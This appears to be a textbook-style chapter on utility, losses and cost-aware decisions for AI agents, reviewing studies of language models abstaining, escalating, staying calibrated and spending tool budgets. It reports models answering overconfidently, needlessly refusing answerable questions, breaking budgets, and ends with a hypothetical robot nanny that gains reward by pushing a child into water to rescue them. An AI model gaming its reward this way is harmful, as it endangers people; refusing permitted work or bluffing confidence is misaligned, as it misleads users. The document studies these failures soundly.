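The figures in the formula must be losses, meaning how much worse the outcome is than under the better choice. Suppose support costs 100 for every student who gets it, and a dropout costs the college 1,100. Putting 100 and 1,100 into the formula gives 0.083, which is wrong because the college would have paid 100 to keep the student, so withholding support loses only 1,000. For the robot, the formula gives 6 / (6 + 144), or 4%, the same limit on the risk of a fall that the standard gamble produced.

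### Declining to answer and handing over

Someone who answers questions can often say "I don't know" instead. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −*k*, and abstaining 0. An answer with a probability *c* of being right has an expected score of *c* − *k*(1 − *c*), which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The threshold rises with the penalty:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
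|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

An examiner can create the same incentives without negative marks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that deducting 3 marks for a wrong answer is equivalent to giving 0 for a wrong answer and 0.75 for abstaining. The switch only changes the scale's unit and zero point, so the best choice stays the same.

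*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) connects this scoring to C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so abstaining can be the better choice only if the penalty is above 1.

Declining to answer can also cause a loss. For example, a customer who gets no answer may have to contact a support desk. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if refusing an answerable question carries a penalty of *r*, the threshold falls to (*k* − *r*)/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for refusing, the threshold is 73%, compared with 91% when refusing carries no penalty.

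An automated system may also be able to pass a case to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assigns a labour cost *c*_l to passing the case on, an error cost *c*_w to a wrong decision, and no cost to a correct one. If the system decides the case itself and has probability *p* of being right, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*_w. It should therefore pass the case on when this exceeds *c*_l, which happens when *p* is below 1 − *c*_l/*c*_w. If an error costs four times as much as a person's time, the threshold is 75%.

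All these thresholds assume that the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated 75% chance of being right are right 75% of the time. An agent that overstates its chances by 10 percentage points and applies a threshold of 75% will act whenever its true chance of being right is above 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for a constant error like this, the expected loss grows with the size of the error, whether the agent overstates or understates its chances.

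*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) shows that a threshold can reduce losses and that the best threshold depends on calibration. The task is to send IT support requests to one of eight queues. With illustrative losses of 0 for the right queue, 1 for a human check and 5 for the wrong queue, the break-even probability is 80%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did best on trial data with a cut-off of 60%. This suggests that it was underconfident, so that requests it scored at 60% went to the right queue more than 60% of the time. On new requests, the cut-off lowered the average loss from 0.763 to 0.472 and the share sent to the wrong queue from 15.3% to 3.5%.

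GPT-4o-mini, a small and older language model, reported 100% confidence on every request in one version of the test but got only 46% of them right, so no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting its confidence to 46% on every request would have sent them all to a person.

### Which estimate to report

The choice of loss also determines which estimate of a quantity is best. Suppose a delivery is equally likely to take 2, 3 or 10 minutes. If the loss is the square of the error, the best estimate is the mean, 5 minutes, with an average loss of 12.7. An estimate of 3 would have an average loss of 16.7. If the loss is the size of the error, the best estimate is the median, 3 minutes, with an average loss of 2.7, compared with 3.3 for an estimate of 5.

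Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the possible 10-minute trip raises the estimate. With absolute error, raising the estimate by a second adds a second of error for each shorter trip and removes a second for each longer one. The best estimate is therefore the median, where a trip is equally likely to be shorter or longer. If underestimating by a minute is nine times as bad as overestimating by one, as it might be for someone with a plane to catch, the best estimate is the time within which 90% of trips finish.

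When probability forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters always get the lowest expected score, which is the best, by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%.

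*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train language models to state their confidence. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and loses some for a poor Brier score. A model could be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, but if the two parts of the reward have equal weight, it would earn less than by making an honest attempt. An answer with a probability *p* of being right, reported honestly, has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberate error earns 0.

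### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Errors carry no penalty, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, however unsure the model is. They argue that the scoring helps explain why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, since developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models.

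Their example is a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Even a modest penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

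The proposed remedy is to state the scoring in the question, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty for a wrong answer. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and scored 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It could therefore correctly answer some of the questions it had previously declined.

The proof shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that reward. That is an empirical question, and comparing two models can't settle it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, so a model that follows stated rules well may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

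### Small models that know the costs

Yamin and colleagues tested whether small language models could apply the yes-or-no threshold when the prompt stated the loss from each kind of mistake. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects including medicine, finance, education and equipment failure, and described each case in prose. One case described a 27-year-old student without a scholarship who had passed none of nine courses.

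First, they gave a model the evidence alone and asked for the probability of the event, such as the student dropping out. They did this five times and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make, and asked for a probability and an action together.

They used five pairs of costs, which put the threshold at 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 or 0.909. They also described each decision in eight ways, grouped into four classes:

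- paying for protection, as an intervention or as insurance
- offsetting a risk, through a bet or a trade
- choosing between a certain payment and one that depends on the event, in two versions
- comparing abstract ratios of losses or of rewards

The threshold was the same in all eight descriptions, and none of the prompts included it. With each decision repeated once, there were 16,000 prompts for each way of questioning a model. The models were three versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 5.1 to 12 billion parameters, and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 2 to 9 billion.

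When the models had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. For example, a model might put the risk of dropping out at 40% and then withhold support, even though the threshold for offering it was 9%. Deciding by coin toss would produce a contradiction half the time, so some models were barely better than chance. The larger models did little better than the smaller ones.

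The models' stated probabilities also changed when payoffs were included. The typical shift was 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between answers. Making support more expensive doesn't change the student's record, so the stakes were altering the models' estimates of the facts. Testing only the final action would not reveal this, because a distorted probability and a misapplied cost can lead to the same wrong choice, or can cancel out and produce the right one.

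Asking the models to work step by step helped with the decisions. Contradictions fell to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models, but the rate was still 15% to 50% for the smaller models. Step-by-step work did not generally stop the beliefs from shifting, although for Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B it kept them about as steady as later training did.

### What training repaired

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the desired behaviour. Each example paired a probability the model had given earlier with the action that probability implied. The training never used the true outcome, because its purpose was to make beliefs and actions agree.

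To find out whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers kept five datasets and some of the descriptions out of the training. For models that they trained to give short answers, the two skills carried over differently:

| | New subject, such as a different field | New way of describing the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the action that fits the stated probability | Error rate within 3 points of familiar subjects for five of six models, and lower for the sixth | Contradictions in 16% to 43% of decisions when training left out a whole class of descriptions |
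| Keeping the probability steady | Shifts two to three times as large as on familiar subjects | Shifts at most 2 points larger |

Even so, the short-answer training improved every model on both measures in every part of the test. The remaining shifts in belief were 2 to 12 points.

Training on written-out calculations gave the most consistent decisions on familiar descriptions, where the three strongest models contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time. It was less reliable on classes of description left out of the training, where Gemma E4B and the two larger Qwen models did worse than their untrained versions did when working step by step. These models seem to have learned to do the calculation for particular kinds of payoff, but not to find the loss from each of the two errors in a new kind.

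In a further experiment, half of the prompts left out one or both costs and put an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of each missing figure. For example, a prompt would give the intervention's duration, about 45 minutes, instead of its cost if the student didn't need it. Without that cost, the threshold can't be calculated, so the right response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

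When untrained models answered directly, they identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. Short-answer training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma and at least 93% for the others. But the trained models still chose the wrong action in 12% to 27% of cases with both costs present. Many of them had done better before training when allowed to work step by step.

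Dividing the work between two fine-tuned models gave the best results. One checks whether all the costs are given and passes complete problems to the other, which does the calculation. This arrangement handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish for five of the six models. The result suggests that recognizing an incomplete problem and solving a complete one are separate skills, at least in models this small.

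The scores measure consistency, not accuracy. A model that put every risk at 50% and acted accordingly would score perfectly on keeping its beliefs steady and on choosing actions that match them. Yamin and colleagues also restrict their findings to small models, and say earlier work found frontier models imperfect but fairly coherent.

### Deciding when to ask a person

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when eight models of very different sizes would hand a decision over to a person. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule in cases of that kind. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person.

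With no costs stated, the models behaved as if they had very different thresholds for escalating. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted figure was over 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost sure to be right. If the models were minimizing expected cost, GPT-5-mini's choices imply that an error is about twice as bad as asking a person, and GPT-5-nano's imply that it is about eleven times as bad. Neither ratio is a mistake in itself, since nobody had told the models the costs. But a company that replaced one model with the other would unintentionally change how many cases reached its staff.

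The researchers then told two of the models that an error cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%. They measured how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

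The costs made almost no difference to the small Qwen model until it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini made some use of them even with minimal reasoning. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences between their results may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations brought its success rate to 100% in nearly every test, including on the film data, which was not used in training. But the model still couldn't judge its own chance of being right, and when the prompts no longer gave an accuracy figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time overall, mainly because extreme cost ratios lead to the same choice for a wide range of accuracies. When errors were four times as costly as escalating, its success rate fell to between 48% and 68%.

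### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models almost never abstain, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. They tested ten models, many of them smaller, cheaper commercial versions such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set written by experts; GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test; and GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Each prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a stated penalty of up to 100 for a wrong answer.

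The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is correct, because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But they also remained about as willing to answer. If a model is 70% confident and the penalty is 10, the threshold for answering is 91%, and answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Abstaining would score 0, so the regret is 2.3. In general, the regret is (1 + *k*) times the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold.

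On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the models made the choice that their own confidence implied between 12% and 62% of the time. Wang and colleagues then replaced those choices with the ones the formula gives for each stated confidence. On a scale where the worst possible score is −1, the models' average scores had ranged from −0.86 to −0.52, and the replacement raised them to between −0.46 and just below 0.

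However, the models were so overconfident that every corrected score was still negative, and each model would have done better by never answering. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, reported an average confidence of 91% on these questions, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 84 points. For models like this, failing to act on their stated confidence is only part of the problem. On GPQA Diamond, where most of the models were much better calibrated, applying the formula still improved every score, by 0.02 to 0.16 on average across all penalties.

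The prompts may also have encouraged answering, since they included the instruction to "provide your best answer". A second version added an instruction to abstain if the model wasn't confident enough, but this made almost no difference.

### Frontier models

Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) responded more to stated penalties. They used the SimpleQA questions and told the models how much credit an abstention would earn, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the penalty rose. The table gives their average scores at a penalty of 1, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. The last column gives their scores when the model also answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

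| | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have done better by abstaining on every question. The check also shows the problem with accuracy scores. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% when the prompt contained no rule, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

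These results don't directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because the models, questions and instructions all differed. The difference in results probably doesn't come from whether the instructions described a reward for abstaining or a penalty, since a small trial by Kalai and colleagues found similar results with either wording.

A model usually has to work out for itself how serious an error would be. UtilityBench, built by Lei and colleagues, tests this with 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. The models mostly didn't see these penalties. Half the questions are answerable, and half call for a refusal or a request for clarification, for example because they rest on a false premise. A right answer or a justified refusal scores 1, an unnecessary refusal scores −2, and a wrong answer loses that question's penalty. The final score runs from 0 for the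 worst possible result to 1 for the best.

Among 20 models, including several from leading developers, the most accurate was not the most useful by this measure:

| | Right on answerable questions | Refused when it should | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

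GPT-5.6 Sol answered more of the questions that it should have refused, and its advantage in accuracy came mainly in subjects where mistakes cause small losses. Lei and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested four models with extra reasoning. The share of answerable questions that the models got right rose by 7 to 18 points, but the share of questions that they correctly refused fell by 9 to 24 points. The overall score rose slightly for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5.

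A plain hint that refusing was allowed improved all four models that received it. An instruction to weigh each question's risk first worked better than the hint for only one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other three seem to have had trouble judging a question's stakes without other questions to compare it with.

The ranking of models depends on the penalties that the researchers chose for errors and unnecessary refusals. To set the penalties for errors, language models acting as judges looked at questions in groups of four and picked the ones where an error would be most and least serious, and a statistical model turned these choices into numbers. On 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with that of 25 human annotators. This supports the order of the penalties more than their sizes, but the threshold for answering depends on the sizes. The ranking of models stayed roughly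 the same when the penalty for an unnecessary refusal was between 0.5 and 4, but began to change noticeably at 8, where a cautious model loses more for each question it needlessly declines.

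## The cost of actions and the value of reaching a goal

Classical planning programs treat every plan that reaches the goal as equally good. If the delivery robot's goal is just to have the sample in the laboratory, such a program rates a direct trip no higher than one that first circles the building until the battery is nearly flat. It also treats all failures as equally bad, so it rates leaving the sample on the shelf no higher than smashing it on the stairs.

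Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of three planning conferences from the 1990s and found 67 papers with a clear definition of a successful plan. In 55 of them, success meant only that the goal held at the end. Goals are popular partly because they make planning easier. A program can work backwards from the goal to the actions that would achieve it, ignore irrelevant facts, and stop once the goal is reached. A utility function that only returns a number for each finished plan gives no such guidance.

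### When a goal is enough

If the agent can't be sure of reaching its goal, it can choose the plan with the best chance of doing so. This is the same as maximizing expected utility if every history that reaches the goal has one utility, *U*_high, and every other history has a lower one, *U*_low. The expected utility of a plan is then

EU(plan) = *U*_low + P(goal | plan) × (*U*_high − *U*_low),

which rises with the probability of success and depends on nothing else about the plan.

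Haddawy and Hanks proved that two-valued functions are the only ones for which a better chance of reaching the goal always means a higher expected utility. At a 2% risk of a fall, for example, the delivery robot's short route succeeds less often than the long one but has the higher expected utility, because a quick delivery is worth more than a slow one. Whenever two successes differ in utility, a slightly riskier plan for the better one can have a higher expected utility than a certain plan for the worse one. Failures can also differ in utility, so a plan with a tiny chance of success may be a bad idea if it usually ends in disaster.

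### Deadlines, partial success and resources

Haddawy and Hanks keep the goals but give each one its own utility function, which allows for partial success. If the goal is to put a block on top of a red block, putting it on a block of another colour might score 0.7, and leaving it on the table might score 0. A goal can also cover a period of time, such as keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.

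A deadline can be gradual too. In one example, a truck delivers tomatoes to a warehouse, and each ton loses value for every minute it is late. After rescaling, a ton delivered in the first minute is worth 40 points, a ton in the second minute 39, and so on down to 1 point in the fortieth. Two plans are both certain to deliver two tons. The first has an even chance of delivering both tons in the first minute or one ton in each of the first two minutes, so it averages 79.5 points. The second has a 40% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute and otherwise delivers both in the second, so it averages 78.8 points, slightly worse than the first.

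If the warehouse needs only 100 tons, any tons beyond that add no value, so we can't simply add the values of separate deliveries. Haddawy and Hanks fix this by counting only the tons that don't take the total above 100.

The agent's overall utility then combines its goals with the resources it uses, such as time, fuel and wear. In the simplest case, where the parts add, the utility of a history *h* is

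U(*h*) = *k*₁U₁(*h*) + … + *kₙUₙ*(*h*) + *k*ᵣUᵣ(*h*).

This is the same weighted sum as for separate attributes, with U₁ to *Uₙ* scoring the goals and Uᵣ scoring the use of resources.

For the delivery robot's one goal, a delivered sample scores 1, a broken one 0, and one still on the shelf 2/3, because its value of 0 lies two-thirds of the way from −100 to 50. For resources, using no effort scores 1 and using 8 units scores 0. The goal covers a range of 150 points and effort a range of 8, so the weights are 150/158 and 8/158, or about 0.95 and 0.05. A quick delivery scores 0.987, a slow one 0.949, and a fall on the short route 0.038. Multiplying these by 158 and subtracting 108 gives the earlier values of 48, 42 and −102.

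Keeping the parts separate also helps the planner rule out unfinished plans. It can calculate the best score such a plan could still get on each goal and on resources, and drop the plan if the total is lower than the score of a plan it already has.

### A charge on each step or a level in the state

A designer can write the cost of doing *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′ as *c*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). The cost may depend on *s*′ because, for example, a robot uses more energy when its wheels slip. The utility of a history is then the value of its final state minus the sum of the costs of its actions.

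The designer can instead make the resource part of the state and base the utility on how much is left at the end. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 2013) does this for a robot that has to get into a laboratory. The robot starts with 200 units of resources. Its utility at the end is the number of units left plus a prize, which is 1,000 for getting in, −1,000 for crashing and 0 for neither. Going directly to the laboratory door uses 50 units and risks a fall down some stairs, while the long way uses 70 and avoids them.

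Suppose each action drains the robot's battery by exactly the amount charged for that action, and each unit left at the end is worth one point. If the robot starts with 200 units and uses 70, it scores the prize plus 130 when we add the remaining units, or the prize minus 70 when we subtract the charges. The two scores differ by 200, the starting level, for every plan, so both methods rank the plans in the same order.

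The methods can disagree if any of this changes:

- If the last few units are needed to get back to the dock, they are worth more than the others. A fixed charge per action can't express this, because the value of a unit depends on how many remain. A utility that isn't proportional to total cost also affects how the agent treats risk.
- If the battery is full, plugging it in adds nothing, so a fixed credit for recharging would be wrong.
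- If the agent discounts later steps by 10% each, using 10 units on the first step costs 10 points, but using them on the eleventh costs only 3.5. The battery ends at the same level either way.

Treating energy use as an action cost keeps the state simple. A robot with 50 possible locations has 50 states, but adding a battery with 100 levels makes 5,000. If the robot could run out of power partway through a trip, the state has to include the battery level, because it affects what the robot can do. The designer must then avoid counting the same energy twice, once as an action cost and again as a lower battery level at the end. If all of the delivery robot's action costs were energy, this mistake would double the effort saved by the short route from 6 to 12, and the robot would accept twice the risk of a fall.

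### What a unit of effort is worth

Putting effort and breakages on the same scale sets an exchange rate between them, which is where the robot's 4% limit on the risk of a fall comes from. The short route saves 6 units of effort, and a broken sample is worth 150 less than a delivered one. If *p* is the probability of a fall, the short route is worth taking only if

150 × *p* < 6, or *p* < 0.04.

At exactly 4%, a hundred trips by the short route save 600 units of effort and lose 600 in four falls. In general, the highest acceptable risk is the effort saved divided by the value at stake:

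| | Effort saved | Value at stake | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6 | 150 | 4% |
| Long route costs 5 instead of 8 | 3 | 150 | 2% |
| All action costs doubled | 12 | 150 | 8% |
| Broken sample scored −1,000 | 6 | 1,050 | 0.57% |

If a unit of effort is a minute of the robot's time, the original figures mean that saving a sample from breaking is worth two and a half hours. A designer who thinks this is too little should change the figures.

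A fixed safety rule, which some designers may prefer to assigning breakages a cost, still implies such costs, and they may be inconsistent. Suppose the robot must avoid any route with more than a 1% risk of a fall. It would make a detour costing 600 units to avoid a risk of 1.1%, which makes sense only if a fall costs more than about 54,500 units. But it would also accept a risk of 0.9% to save one unit, which makes sense only if a fall costs less than about 111.

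Scoring success or cost alone also gives strange results. *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that can maximize either its success rate or its efficiency, which is 1 divided by the cost. If the delivery robot maximized its success rate, it would take the long route however long the detour was. If it maximized efficiency, the short route would score 1/2 and the long one 1/8. If a failed trip scored 0, the robot would take the short route unless the risk of a fall was above 75%. Neither measure accounts for how bad it is to break the sample.

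### How the cost of a step changes the best policy

The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook has a well-known example of this trade-off. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high. It starts in the bottom left corner, and the second square of the middle row is a wall. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, to the left of it 10% of the time, and to the right of it 10% of the time. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is.

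Because moves can go wrong, a fixed list of moves isn't a good plan. Going up twice and then right three times would reach the good exit if every move worked, but it does so only about 33% of the time. The agent needs a policy instead, and value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, can find the best one.

The best policy depends on the cost of each step. The textbook's third edition gives these ranges, with other policies in the gaps between them:

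| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| 0.04 | Usually go the long way round, but accept some risk near the bad exit |
| Between 0 and 0.0221 | Take no risks at all |
| Below 0, so that each step is a benefit | Stay in the grid and avoid both exits |

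When the penalty for each step is very small, an agent next to the bad exit walks into the wall on the opposite side of its square. It can't slip into the exit this way, but it leaves the square only when it slips sideways, which happens on one move in five.

When the cost per step is very high, the agent in that square takes the bad exit on purpose. If it heads for the good exit, it takes 2.33 steps on average and reaches an exit with an average value of 0.75, because it sometimes slips into the bad one. If it heads for the bad exit, it takes 1.38 steps on average and the average value is −0.82. Trying for the good exit therefore gains 1.57 points but takes 0.95 more steps, so it is worth it only if a step costs less than 1.57 / 0.95, or about 1.65. The textbook's figure of 1.6284 is slightly too low, as is its 0.4278, which should be about 0.4526.

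Gao (2021), in *Lecture 18 Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, concludes that better conditions generally make the best policy more cautious. A designer who raises the cost of each step to make a robot hurry will therefore also make it take more risks. A deadline can also make an agent take more risks. With only three moves left, an agent in the third square of the bottom row has to go straight up past the bad exit to have any chance of reaching the good one, whereas with a hundred it can go the long way round.

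The grid also shows that small differences in where the costs go may not matter. The textbook subtracts 0.04 for every square the agent occupies before it exits, so reaching the good exit in ten moves scores 0.60. Hahsler, in *MDP*, instead subtracts 0.04 for every move except the one into an exit, so the same history scores 0.64. Every history that reaches an exit gains the same 0.04, so the expected utility from the starting square rises from 0.705 to 0.745 and the best policy stays the same. In Hahsler's version, an agent in the third square of the bottom row can expect 0.651 by going the long way and 0.633 by taking the shortcut, so the choice is close even at this low cost.

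### The cost of thinking

Working out a plan also uses time and energy. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat a computation as an action with its own cost. Its benefit is the expected improvement in what the agent then does, so a computation that can't change the agent's choice isn't worth doing.

Suppose the delivery robot estimates a 5% risk of a fall, but a detailed simulation would show whether the risk is really 2% or 8%, which are equally likely. Without the simulation, the robot takes the long route and gets 42. If the simulation gives 2%, the robot switches to the short route and gets 45 on average; if it gives 8%, the robot keeps to the long route. The simulation therefore gains 3 points half the time, an average of 1.5, and is worth running only if it costs less than that. If the only possible results were 4.5% and 5.5%, the robot would take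 the long route either way, and the simulation would be worthless.

An agent can't calculate the value of every possible computation exactly, because that would itself take time. Russell and Wefald therefore use approximations, such as considering one computation at a time and assuming that the agent will act immediately afterwards.

### Can language-model agents find the cheapest plan?

Language models increasingly act as agents that call tools, such as search engines and booking services, and many of these calls cost money. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could finish a task at the lowest total price. Its 381 questions were about travel, such as choosing a restaurant or a place to stay that fits a person's preferences.

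Each task had a fixed sequence of steps, and each step had a basic tool with a random price between 15 and 25. Composite tools did several consecutive steps in one call, and each cost the total price of those steps plus or minus a random amount. The model could see all the prices and had to decide which steps to combine. The researchers checked whether its calls exactly matched the cheapest sequence.

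| | Correct final answer, 5 steps | Cheapest sequence, 5 steps | Cheapest sequence, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% | not reported |
| Simple rule that uses only basic tools | not applicable | 10.8% | 3.4% |

These five models would have scored about the same on a test that graded only their final answers. GPT-4o got nearly as many answers right as GPT-5, but it was barely better than the simple rule at finding the lowest-cost sequence.

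Longer tasks are harder partly because they have more sequences to compare. If every run of consecutive steps except the whole task has its own composite tool, a five-step task can be done in 15 ways and an eight-step task in 127. Models that listed more possible sequences before starting did better. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm would solve these problems exactly, so an agent that can run code may not need to compare the sequences itself.

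Under exact match, a sequence that costs even slightly more than the cheapest one counts as a complete miss. The models found the cheapest sequence more often when the price differences were larger. Almost all of GPT-5's overspending on the five-step tasks came from runs with redundant calls.

Qian and colleagues also changed the conditions partway through some tasks. Unannounced price changes lowered performance the most. GPT-5's exact-match rate fell by about 20 percentage points, and by far more in the hardest version, to 34.9%. Banning a tool altered the cheapest sequence more than changing the prices did, but it lowered performance less. This is probably because the models received a message about a ban, whereas they had to notice a price change themselves.

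### Knowing when to spend more

In CostBench, the models knew in advance which tools would complete the task. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, tested the harder decision of whether a low-cost source of information is good enough. They define the utility of a history as *R* − λ*C* if the answer is right and −λ*C* if it is wrong, where *R* is the value of a right answer, *C* is the total cost and λ is the exchange rate between them. Going over budget has a utility of minus infinity, so any history that stays within budget is better than any that exceeds it.

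A keyword search cost 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260. With *R* at 1,000 and λ at 1, the deep-research tool would be worth using only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 26 percentage points.

The 304 tasks included 115 where the answer could be found only through deep research and 72 where a cheap search was enough. A scripted agent that always bought deep research, and could then read the correct answer, succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks. But it succeeded on only 12.2% of the tasks that called for saving money, because it kept going over budget. An agent can therefore ignore costs and still have a high overall success rate.

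Three language models did much worse when they had to choose among the priced tools. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer, stayed within budget and looked at the relevant kind of evidence. Claude Sonnet succeeded on 24.0% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4% and GPT-5.4 on 3.9%. GPT-5.4 spent the least per task but the most per success, because it often gave up or answered from memory.

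The researchers then varied the budget. On the 115 tasks that required deep research, a successful plan cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never bought deep research with a budget of 202, which was too small for a successful plan. With larger budgets it still rarely did so, buying it once with 370 and three times with 644. Gemini made the opposite mistake on the 72 easy tasks, where its use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4% as the budget grew from 90 to 480. It had no good reason to spend more, because a larger budget doesn't make the cheap evidence worse.

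Wu and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, as coding agents. Those agents had a different price list, and the researchers couldn't determine which priced actions they took, so the results don't show whether these models spend well. For the three models that used the priced tools, the main results come from one attempt per task with one style of prompt.

Two other studies found problems with budgets. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents often broke firm spending limits, and putting feedback about costs in the prompt didn't reliably prevent this. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), some models could pick out the single most useful tool call when the budget was very tight, but they ranked the calls less well when the budget allowed more.

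## Scoring states, steps or whole histories

A designer must decide whether to score states, steps or whole histories. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) shows how this choice can go wrong with a robot nanny. A child whom the robot has rescued from the water scores 0.5. A child in the water scores −0.2, and this penalty is smaller than the reward for a rescue because a child who falls in won't necessarily drown. Suppose the robot collects a state's score each time the child enters that state, and gets 0 while a dry child goes on playing. If the robot is confident that it can pull the child out, then pushing them in and rescuing them earns −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and it can do this repeatedly.

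Each score is sensible by itself, and the problem comes from adding them up. The designer wanted to reward the robot for ending a danger, but the sum is the same even if the robot caused the danger.

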